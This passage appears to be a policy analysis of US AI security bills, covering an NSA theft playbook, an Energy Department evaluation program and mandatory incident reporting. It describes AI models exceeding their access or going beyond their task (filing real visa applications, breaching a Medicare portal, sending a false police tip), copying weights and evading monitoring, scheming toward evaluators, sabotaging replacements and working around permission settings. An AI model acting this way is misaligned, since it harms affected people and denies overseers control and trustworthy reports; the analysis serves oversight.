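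The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the pilot as a program for frontier AI developers, but the bill admits only those that provide services to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. A developer with no such customers could not join, even if its models were among the most attractive to foreign spies. The program also may not establish "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development, so the center could warn a company about an attack but could not use the program to issue general guidance on preventing one.

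Section 704 would have the center offer researchers a test-bed, a secure environment where they could study companies' models before release with the companies' consent. The NSA would use the researchers' findings to advise companies, which would not have to follow the advice.

This idea had already appeared in a 2024 Senate draft, listed in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), which included a test-bed that Congress left out when it passed section 6504. Some of S. 4615's wording seems left over from that period. The bill directs the NSA to use resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also renumbers section 6504 as if Congress had never added the theft guidance.

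The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill on July 20, 2026. Chairman Rick Crawford said in a committee statement (2026) that the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". One provision would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

Members also proposed AI security measures for the fiscal 2027 defense bill. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft would create a Defense Department program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June dealt with protecting model weights from foreign adversaries. It would also have the Pentagon set up a group of analysts to monitor China's progress toward artificial general intelligence.

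The defense bill was unusually contentious in 2026. The House passed it by only 216 votes to 212 on July 22, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House leaders also planned to attach a disputed voting bill to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. An AI measure attached to the defense bill can therefore be affected by disputes unrelated to AI.

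### Terrorism, biosecurity and public health

The *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, H.R. 1736, would have the Department of Homeland Security assess each year how terrorist organizations are using generative AI, including for propaganda, recruitment, and attempts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department would also recommend countermeasures to Congress. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in February 2025, and the House passed it that November.

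An assessment under H.R. 1736 would probably cover propaganda better than weapons. Terrorist groups publish their propaganda, so analysts can collect it and look for signs of AI. If a member of a group asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen and gets no useful answer, the only record may be in the developer's logs. The bill gives the department no right to see those logs, so the department would have to rely on companies' cooperation, informants or criminal investigations.

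Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and health emergencies in July 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* would have required the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons. The *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act* would have required the department to write a strategy for dealing with such threats. Neither bill became law before the 118th Congress ended.

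Public health planning has an advantage over the NSA's playbook because most of it doesn't depend on AI companies. Disease surveillance, stockpiles and rapid vaccine production help against an outbreak whether or not AI contributed to it. They would also help if a developer had already released a model's weights to the public. A shutdown power would be of little use then, because an official could order the company to stop distributing the weights but could not retrieve the copies people had downloaded.

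Section 614 of S. 4615 is a narrower measure. It would have the Director of National Intelligence decide which intelligence agencies need information on foreign biological threats and send it to them. It covers intelligence sharing in general and does not call for a study of what AI models can do.

Most of the assessments in these bills go to a committee, but another one in S. 4615 could have more immediate effects. Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the risks of certain AI exports, including US model weights and advanced chips, at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed them. The director could not veto a license, but the department would in practice have to wait for the analysis.

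### What a plan can change

Voluntary advice is more likely to work against theft than against most other AI dangers, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model does not want a competitor to get it for free. The NSA may also know how foreign hackers operate, which the company cannot easily learn itself. Companies have much less reason to contribute to the voluntary incident databases.

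AI companies' interests still differ from the country's. Strict security slows research because engineers have to work on isolated machines, ask permission to see code and wait for background checks. A company that accepts these delays may fall behind a rival that does not. If a foreign military steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, the developer bears only a small part of the damage. A playbook can explain what good security requires, but many companies will probably adopt only the measures that make commercial sense.

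H.R. 3919 would have addressed this gap by requiring the NSA to study whether there was a level of security that private companies could not reach without government help, and what that help would look like. Congress kept the advice but dropped the study. Officials could have used the findings to argue for stronger powers, or Congress could have learned that companies were managing well enough on their own.

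This weakens the case that planning laws prepare the way for stronger ones, at least in this instance. But section 6601 does not prevent the NSA from raising the question, and the intelligence committees can ask for a classified briefing at any time. Congress, wary of regulation, may also have been willing to pass only a short law with no hint of government control. Supporters could reasonably prefer that to a better bill that failed.

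Any plan also depends on companies reporting attacks to the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which set up a voluntary process for sharing information about cyber threats, expired on January 30, 2026. Congress was still considering its renewal in April, according to the Congressional Research Service. S. 4615 would protect information that companies shared through its pilot program from public-records laws, but only companies allowed into the program would benefit.

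### When the model itself misbehaves

H.R. 3919 lists autonomy and self-improvement among the capabilities that would make a stolen model dangerous. It has no provision for a model that uses those abilities against its developer's wishes.

If a model under test copies its own weights to a rented server, the copying may be "unauthorized" replication, which fits the bill's definition of theft. But the playbook covers theft by "threat actors", meaning nation-states and others with large resources, and counting the model as one would be a stretch. Section 6601 more clearly excludes this case, because its guidance concerns nation-state adversaries.

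Some of the protections against spies would also help against a runaway model. Limits on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights slow down both, and detailed logs could reveal either one. A rule that two employees must approve any transfer of weights would also help, provided that the model could not imitate the employees or use their accounts.

Other protections would help much less. A foreign hacker has to break in, whereas the model already runs on the company's servers, and the company may have given it passwords and the job of writing code for them. Background checks and security clearances are no use against it. A model can also do serious damage without leaving those servers, for example by deleting a customer's records or falsifying safety test results, neither of which involves theft.

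Theft and loss of control would also need different responses. After a theft, a company tries to find out how the intruder got in, closes the gap and calls the FBI, and it can usually keep its own copy of the model running. After a loss of control, someone has to decide whether to switch the model off and work out which customers that would harm. The company also has to find every copy and determine whether it can trust the code and logs the model has touched. H.R. 3919, S. 3202 and section 6601 do not call for a plan covering any of this.

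The closest provision is section 703 of S. 4615, which covers AI agents in the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence would have to issue policies on their use, and consider requiring agencies to log agents' actions, reverse unauthorized ones and monitor agents for "unexpected behavior". The director could not let an outside agency use the intelligence agencies' information in an agent until a review of access controls was complete. These are sensible precautions against loss of control, but they apply only to the government's handling of its own information.

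The NSA can plan for misbehaving models in private hands without a new law. Section 6504 lets the agency's director give the AI Security Center other functions, and the agency has helped write voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their users' intent. CISA has also produced playbooks and run exercises under its existing authority. The agencies could write a much better plan for a loss of control than the one in H.R. 3919, but they would still need the developer's agreement to carry it out.

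## The proposed Energy Department evaluation program

The NSA could give developers good advice on security, but it would need their permission to examine a model or visit a data center. S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers of the largest models to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over requested materials, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. They could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

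### Which developers would have to take part

S. 2938 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for its reporting rules. The threshold is fairly easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computing power they used, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A small model may gain much of a larger one's ability through distillation while staying below the threshold.

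The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law, which is about as hard as passing a new bill. The department therefore could not add a dangerous small model on its own, whereas H.R. 3919 would let the NSA director decide which models its playbook covers.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company that downloaded a large open model and retrained it heavily would probably count as a developer. The bill does not exempt foreign developers, though the government would struggle to collect fines from a company with no American offices or assets.

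A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start a training run, so they cover the months when a company may use a new model in its own research before selling it. The ban on deployment would not stop that internal use, because it covers only access "outside the custody of the developer". But a company that refused to take part in the program would owe fines even if it never released the model.

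Besides code, training data and weights, the department could request details of how the developer designed and trained the system. It could also request the system's "interface engine", which may be a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. Requests must be for material "necessary to carry out the program", but the bill provides no way to appeal them. A company that thought the department did not need its entire training set would have to refuse and argue the point in court, possibly while fines added up.

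### What the department would test for

The program would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators. It also covers significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Laboratory tests cannot show how many jobs a model will eliminate, though they can show whether it will help someone attack a water plant.

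The definition of loss of control is much wider than the usual one. It covers subverting a shutdown mechanism and any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A customer service chatbot that offered an unauthorized discount would meet that definition, even if its operator corrected it a minute later.

Such wording would mostly make a testing program's reports longer. It would be alarming in a law that banned dangerous models, because almost every model breaks a rule sometimes, so Congress would need to narrow the definition before attaching any ban to it.

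The department would have to test models against jailbreaks at least as good as those it expects in the real world, using red teams (people who play the attacker) as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Where feasible, the program would also arrange independent assessments and "blind model evaluations". It is unclear who would be blind. Hiding the developer's name from the assessors would guard against favoritism. Hiding the test from the model would do more to catch scheming, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, but it is much harder to do with a capable model.

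### Whether the department could block a dangerous model

Under section 4(b), no one may deploy an advanced AI system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires developers to participate in the program and give the department the materials it requests. A developer can meet both requirements however badly its model performs. The bill has no passing score, certificate or approval step, and developers do not have to follow the recommendations in their test reports.

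Other parts of the bill support this reading. The department would have to recommend licensing requirements to Congress, which would make little sense if the bill had already created a license. The only rule the bill expressly lets the Secretary propose is a new definition of an advanced system, and even that needs Congress's approval, so it would be odd for the bill to let the Secretary ban a product without saying so.

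The sponsors did not describe an approval process either. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, said developers would have to "submit product information" before deploying new technology. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* was more accurate, describing a duty to submit models for testing before release.

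The bill may require even less than that, because the program would "offer" testing and no clause requires testing to finish before release. A developer that had enrolled and answered every request could argue that it was in compliance and launch its model while the testers were still working. The department would reply that a company that releases its product before the test has not participated in the program. A court would have to settle the dispute, which Congress could avoid by adding a sentence on timing.

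The strongest argument that the bill contains a hidden power to block models is that it leaves "participate" undefined. An Energy Secretary could write terms of participation that required developers to fix serious hazards before release. A developer that ignored those terms would no longer be participating and so could not deploy its model, which would make the program close to a licensing system.

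A court would probably reject those terms. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The Court has also been skeptical of agencies that claim major new powers from vague wording. But a lawsuit can take months or years, and a small developer might accept the department's terms rather than risk fines of $1 million a day.

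The department would have more leverage over a company that withheld information. Because the ban applies to the person, not a particular model, a developer that refused to supply data on one system would be barred from deploying any advanced system, including those the department had already tested. "Deploy" also includes providing access, so the ban might extend to serving existing customers. A dispute over documents could in theory force a company to withdraw all its frontier models.

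That would closely resemble a shutdown, but the company could end it by handing over the documents, so the duty to take part in testing remains a condition of release rather than a shutdown power.

### Contingency plans and advice to Congress

Unlike the NSA playbook, the program's contingency plans would cover models that misbehave when no spy is involved. The plans would also draw on tests of actual models. For example, if testers saw a model try to copy its weights to another server, the department could recommend which network connections to cut and where to look for copies.

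The bill sets no deadline for these plans, does not specify who should receive them, and does not require developers to adopt them or rehearse an emergency with the government. Developers also would not have to report adverse incidents when they happened. The department could probably request records of an incident as part of its testing, but it would first have to know that the incident had occurred.

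Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. The department would have up to 90 days to set up the program, which might leave nine months for testing. The recommendation would have to cover licensing and certification, and suggest any new agency or funding that oversight might need. It would also have to outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which could help officials notice a large unreported training run.

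The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and each version would include options for dealing with "scenarios of imminent concern identified through testing". An annual report is a poor way to warn Congress of imminent danger, but a worried Secretary could call the White House or the committee chairs sooner. If Congress let the program expire after seven years, the duty to participate would presumably lapse too.

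### Why the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal did not explain why they chose the Energy Department when they announced the bill. They probably chose it for its national laboratories. A tester can judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is accurate only by knowing the right answer, which is often classified. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia employ people who know it and are allowed to discuss it with each other. Anthropic has worked with the department's nuclear security agency since 2024 to test its models for information about nuclear weapons.

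Several of the laboratories also study dangerous pathogens, and Idaho National Laboratory tests the security of the control systems that run power grids and factories. The laboratories' supercomputers could help the department run large models without sending the weights to a commercial data center.

The case is weaker for loss of control and scheming. Knowing how to build a warhead does not help much in detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities, and many of the experts on that work at AI companies, CAISI, its British counterpart and a few nonprofits. The department could hire some of these experts or pay them for independent assessments, but the bill gives it no new money for either.

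### Objections to the program

Critics of AI regulation worry most about delay. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the bill came as the White House warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. A few weeks can matter commercially when rivals release models every few months. The bill does not require developers to wait for results, but open-ended requests for materials could still slow them down, so a fixed testing period would help both sides.

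Another objection is that outsiders could not check classified tests. The bill requires no public report, although Blumenthal said the program would provide the public with information about AI, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Test results would go to the developer, and recommendations based on them would go to Congress, which could publish the recommendations.

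Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public report on how a model helps with nuclear weapons would be dangerous. The department could still publish its methods and a short summary of each result. The voluntary testing framework of June 2026 has already prompted similar complaints. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), five senators questioned its opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security.

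Developers worry instead about whether the government can keep their secrets. If several companies sent their weights and code to one program, a single break-in could expose all of it. S. 2938 sets no security standard for this material and, unlike S. 5061, does not exempt it from public-records laws, though existing law generally protects trade secrets. Nuclear laboratories are better placed than most agencies to guard it. The department could also reduce the danger by testing a model on the developer's computers when it did not need a copy.

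The program would also overlap with CAISI's testing of frontier models. S. 2938 does not mention CAISI or require the two offices to share results, so a developer might have to answer the same questions twice. Supporters can reply that CAISI is small and that companies can refuse its requests. Those limits are a good argument for giving some agency compulsory access, but they do not explain why Congress should build a new program rather than give CAISI that power and let it use the laboratories.

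The most serious objection is that no one would have to act on the results. MacKenzie explained in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill partly because testing would give Congress data for later oversight. Testing first is a sensible way to write a licensing law, since nobody yet knows which results should rule out a release. But it assumes that Congress will act on the data before a serious accident.

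A report that found a model dangerous might also influence its developer without any new law. If the company released the model anyway and someone got hurt, the victim's lawyers could use the report to argue that the company knew of the danger. They would need to obtain the report first, which could be difficult if it was classified.

### The September 2026 push for a vote

The bill had made no progress by the summer of 2026. Legisletter's *S. 2938* page listed no action after September 29, 2025, when the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and Congress came under pressure to respond.

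*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that recent attacks by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The push appears to have concerned the 2025 text, because Solender's article links to S. 2938 as introduced. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) also referred to the bill as the one the senators had introduced the previous fall. They did not need a new bill, since the same Congress was still sitting. The closest thing to a new version is the matching part of Senator Blackburn's broader AI bill. By September the political situation had changed, mainly outside Congress.

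Republican leaders were not persuaded. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before recessing until after the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Democrats were not optimistic either. Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

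That week, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would seek unanimous consent for a different bill, which would require a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. One objection can block a bill under that procedure, and Senator Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked this one the same day, according to *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026). S. 2938 would require much more of companies, so it would almost certainly have needed 60 votes and several days of floor time.

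The bill also faced competition from the senators who controlled its path to a vote. Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader, decides what reaches the floor. Both were working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) called their bill the only viable option before 2027. In October the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee proposed another framework, for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

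The Senate does not appear to have voted on S. 2938 before the election. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that, as of September 28, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

As chair of a subcommittee, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about a July cyberattack that began with an OpenAI test and hit Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that at a hearing on September 30 he called for new AI regulation and promised another bill, which would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Such a law could give a developer a financial reason to act on a bad test result, which S. 2938 would let it ignore.

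## Mandatory incident reports to the Commerce Department

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would require incident reports to the Commerce Department both before and after a model's release. It would also cover some near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. S. 2938 would let government testers study a model before its release, but it would not require developers to report problems that arise afterward.

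No federal law now clearly requires AI companies to report incidents to the Commerce Department. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that existing disclosure duties depend on other kinds of harm. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A developer that catches its model deceiving testers may not have to tell anyone. In October a White House task force told AI companies that they had to disclose incidents, but it named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

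### Which models the bill would cover

The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations setting "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and to designate those models and their developers. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model could do the things the bill makes reportable. Commerce could therefore cover a small but dangerous model that falls below the fixed computing threshold in S. 2938. A company that retrained someone else's model would count as a developer if its changes pushed the model over a threshold.

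That is a tight schedule for federal regulations, because agencies usually publish a draft, collect comments and answer them first. The bill has no default threshold, so developers would not have to report incidents until Commerce finished setting one.

The text also does not make clear how new models would come under the law. If Commerce designated models by name, a model still in training would be exempt until the department learned of it and added it to the list. If Commerce designated a class, such as every model above a certain score on a hacking test, new models in that class would be covered automatically. The text seems to allow either approach, but designating a class would be much more useful.

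### The seven kinds of reportable activity

| Subject | What a developer would report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting control | A model trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access | Excludes some behavior seen only in tests |
| Model weights | Unauthorized access, theft or attempted theft, or a model trying to send out weights itself | An attempted theft must have had a credible chance of success |
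| Cyberattacks | Abilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure | The risk to national security or public safety must be serious |
| AI research | Evidence that a model can greatly speed up or automate the development of advanced AI | The model must have shown this "when unprompted" |
| Weapons | Abilities that could help people get chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise get | Same as for cyberattacks |
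| Near-misses | Any of the above that was reasonably likely to happen but did not, because of luck | Excludes cases the developer's own safeguards stopped |
| Other dangers | Anything Commerce adds by regulation | Must relate to serious harm to national security or public safety |

The entries on cyberattacks and weapons cover a model's capabilities, even those it has not used. If tests in March showed that a designated model could break into power grid software, its developer would have to report that within a week, even if the release was planned for June. The government would get an early warning without running its own tests, but it could not delay the release.

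Commerce would designate many models for having these abilities, so some developers would probably have to file a report almost immediately after designation. The bill does not make clear whether a slightly better score on the next test would require another report.

The exclusion for tests applies only to the first entry and has three conditions: the behavior came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in "production deployment", and the behavior does not indicate that the model would act similarly in real use. For example, an unreleased model might try to sabotage its replacement after testers tell it that they will replace it tomorrow. The developer need not report this if it concludes that the model would not act similarly in real use. If customers are already using the model, the developer has to report it.

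The third condition gives the developer a lot of discretion. The developer decides whether behavior in a test predicts behavior in real use, which is one of the hardest questions in AI safety, and it has an incentive to avoid filing a report.

Tests that go wrong in unplanned ways fall outside the exclusion. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. No evaluator was trying to elicit this behavior. But it is debatable whether the model was evading oversight or gaining unauthorized access, since the form was public and the model may have just been trying to finish its task.

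The provision on weights is also ambiguous. It covers a model that tries to transfer weights "outside of a testing environment". This could mean moving weights out of a test environment, which would be among the most alarming things a model could do in a test, or it could exclude attempts made during tests.

### Harm averted by luck

The near-miss clause applies when one of the first five kinds of incident was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but "was prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to" the developer's safeguards. These circumstances include a third party's conduct and a user's lack of ability or intent. For example, if a chatbot gives workable instructions for a nerve agent to a student who is only curious, the absence of harm does not excuse the developer from reporting it.

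This rule is sensible because the next user may not be a harmless student. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near-misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

The word "only" excludes some useful cases, though. If four safeguards fail and the fifth stops an attack, the near-miss clause does not apply because the company's own controls prevented the harm. Federal guidance from October 2026 defines a near-miss more broadly, based on whether an event created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

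### Deadlines and penalties

A developer would have to file its first report within seven days at most, and Commerce would have to set a shorter deadline for incidents that present an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The first report could be incomplete, and the developer would supplement it as it learned more.

The seven days run from discovery, and H.R. 9477 does not require developers to look for incidents, so a company that monitors its models badly could report very late without breaking the law. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Under the bill, the seven days would have started in late September at the earliest.

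H.R. 9477 also would not require companies to tell victims. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. If the bill had covered the model, Commerce should have heard about the breach within a week, but nobody would have been required to tell Australia.

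When a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform the House Speaker, the House minority leader, both Senate leaders and the chairs of six committees. It would not have to inform the senior minority members of those committees. Moran's office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the 48-hour notice would cover evidence that a model can autonomously improve itself. The bill's text would require Commerce to pass on such evidence within 48 hours only if it also showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

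Commerce would have 30 days to inform the same people of a supplemental report. The bill appears to set no deadline for passing on a first report that is not urgent. This may well be a drafting mistake. Under the bill as written, Congress might not hear about a serious but contained incident until the developer sent a supplemental report.

Penalties of up to $2 million a day could cost a developer as much as $60 million for a report 30 days late. Before imposing a penalty, Commerce would have to give the developer notice and a chance for a hearing. It would also have to consider how serious the violation was, how much the developer was to blame and whether it had tried to comply.

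### An example from discovery to Congress

Suppose the bill is law and Commerce's regulations give developers 24 hours to report an ongoing danger. A company uses a designated model to manage software updates for its customers, including a water utility.

On March 6, 2028, a monitoring tool flags an odd login, and an engineer takes it for a bug. On March 8, the company's security team reads the logs and finds that the model switched off part of its own monitoring and opened an account on a rented server. The company now reasonably believes that the model evaded oversight, so it must report by March 15.

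At noon on Friday, March 10, the team discovers that the model has used the account to enter the utility's control system and is still connected. Because this is an ongoing risk, the company files an urgent report at noon on Saturday. Commerce has until noon on Monday, March 13, a week after the first warning sign, to inform the congressional leaders. On March 24 the company sends a supplement explaining the cause, which Commerce must pass on by April 23.

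If the model had never reached the utility, the company could have waited until March 15, and Commerce would have had no fixed deadline for telling Congress about the first report.

On Saturday afternoon, Commerce can warn the utility, call in CISA and ask the company to suspend the model. But H.R. 9477 gives Commerce no power to order a suspension, so the company could refuse, for example by arguing that a suspension would leave thousands of other customers without security updates.

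### What officials could do with a report

The bill would exempt developers' submissions from public-records laws and preserve their trade-secret protection and legal privilege. No one could use a report in a lawsuit, prosecution or administrative case against the developer that filed it. Federal agencies and state and local governments could not use reports to regulate a developer or bring enforcement actions against it.

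One exception covers enforcement of the reporting duty. The main other exception lets any agency use the information "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. A developer would still be liable for the underlying incident if someone could prove the case with independently obtained information.

In the example, CISA could use the report to help the utility disconnect its control system. If a foreign spy had caused the incident, the FBI could use the report to pursue the spy, because the ban on enforcement protects only the developer. A consumer protection agency could not use the report to fine the developer for advertising the model as safe, and would need other evidence, perhaps from the utility.

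The bill is less clear on whether Commerce could use a report of a danger to restrict a model under an older law, such as the one it used to apply export controls to one company's models in June 2026. Such an order would regulate the developer, which the bill forbids, but it would also mitigate a national security risk, which the bill allows. The text favors the government because the exception says that "nothing in this paragraph" may limit that use. The developer would reply that almost every safety rule is meant to prevent a risk, so this reading would leave little of the ban on regulation.

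A court might reasonably distinguish an emergency response to a specific danger from ordinary rules and punishment, but Congress should write that distinction into the bill so that officials do not have to guess during an emergency. Either way, the exception only lets agencies use information, not restrict a model.

### Why "corrective action" is not a power over models

The Commerce Secretary could "require corrective action, including the production of omitted records or materials". Read alone, this clause might seem to allow an order to switch off a dangerous model.

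The clause appears in a list of powers that the Secretary may use "to enforce this section", and the duty the section places on developers is to report incidents. A company whose model attacks a water utility has not violated the section if it reports the attack on time, so the Secretary has nothing to correct. The bill's example, producing missing records, supports this reading. The power to ask the Attorney General for an injunction also supports it, because that power covers violations of the section and refusals to obey orders or subpoenas issued to enforce it.

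Commerce could probably interpret the clause somewhat broadly. For example, if a company missed a deadline because it kept no logs, the department could plausibly order it to start keeping them. An order to retrain the model or take it offline would be very hard to defend.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would go further than H.R. 9477 by letting a government agency require a developer to improve its security after an incident. H.R. 9477 would require developers to describe the steps they were taking to reduce the risk, but Commerce could not reject those steps as inadequate.

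### Vague triggers and too many reports

The first kind of reportable activity has no minimum severity. AI coding agents sometimes work around a permission setting because it blocks their task. That could count as circumventing safeguards, and a widely used agent might do it thousands of times a day. With fines of $2 million a day for failing to report an incident, a cautious legal department would report nearly everything.

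The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that governments should define reportable events narrowly and that voluntary channels are generally better for near-misses and minor anomalies. Its concern about the volume of reports is reasonable, but companies have little reason to volunteer their most embarrassing near-misses, which are often the ones officials most need to see. Commerce could keep the near-miss rule and let developers send routine cases in a monthly batch, but Congress would first have to relax the seven-day deadline.

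The trigger for AI research is too narrow. It covers only models that speed up AI development "when unprompted", but researchers normally ask a model to do this work. A strict reading would exclude a model that could run most of a laboratory's research on request.

The bill also depends on developers knowing what their models do. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and AI agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Commerce could designate such a model, but its developer might know nothing about copies running on other people's machines. The people running those copies would not have to report unless they had substantially modified the model.

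### Candor and liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Without legal protection, a company's lawyers would probably edit the report until officials could learn very little from it.

H.R. 9477 would protect incident reports much more strongly than S. 5061, whose voluntary database would leave them open to use in lawsuits. The protection covers the report and anything created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it, but not the original logs or engineers' messages to each other during the incident. An injured person who knew about the incident could still demand those in court. But the reports would be secret and the bill does not require notice to victims, so some people would never learn that they had a case.

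The ban on using reports to regulate could also weaken future rules. Kolt and Brass argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that reports would help policymakers design better-targeted regulation. Under H.R. 9477, if an agency learned from several reports that the same safeguard kept failing, it might have to gather the evidence again from other sources before requiring a better one. Congress could still pass a law after hearing about the problem from Commerce.

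A narrower ban would make more sense. Congress could stop agencies from punishing a company on the basis of its own report but let them use the reports, with names removed, to write rules for all developers. Companies would lose some protection, though they would probably mind a general rule much less than a fine or a lawsuit.

### Who would read the reports

The bill requires reports to the Commerce Secretary but does not name an office to handle them. CAISI is the obvious choice, despite its small budget and unsettled leadership. Commerce's export control bureau is an alternative that has investigators and experience with sensitive information, but developers might be less frank with it because it can restrict their exports.

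*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the choice between a regulatory and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main decisions in setting up a reporting system. CAISI would be Commerce's closest equivalent to NASA in aviation incident reporting, if Congress gave it enough staff.

H.R. 9477 provides no money for handling these reports. Commerce would need someone on duty on weekends, because the 48 hours start when it receives a report. That person would need to know enough about AI to tell a real loss of control from a strange but harmless log entry, and know whom to call at CISA or the NSA. The bill lets Commerce coordinate with other agencies but does not require a plan for it.

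### GovAI's recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations for state and European reporting laws. H.R. 9477 meets three of them fairly well. It covers some near-misses, it covers models in testing and internal use once Commerce has designated them, and it protects companies that report. GovAI suggests piloting such protections, whereas Moran's bill would make them permanent and national from the start. A pilot could show whether companies report more when they have legal protection, and how much injured people lose because of it.

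The bill does much less to ensure that anyone learns from an incident. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it. It also wants developers to plan repairs, officials to check that developers make them, and the whole industry to hear the lessons. Under H.R. 9477, Commerce could investigate whether a company had obeyed the reporting law, but the bill does not provide for an independent inquiry into why the model misbehaved.

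Commerce could fill some of these gaps by regulation, such as by specifying which logs a complete report must draw on. A repair requirement would need new legislation and would bring the law closer to a shutdown power, because a regulator that can demand repairs will eventually want to keep the model offline until they are done.

### State reporting deadlines

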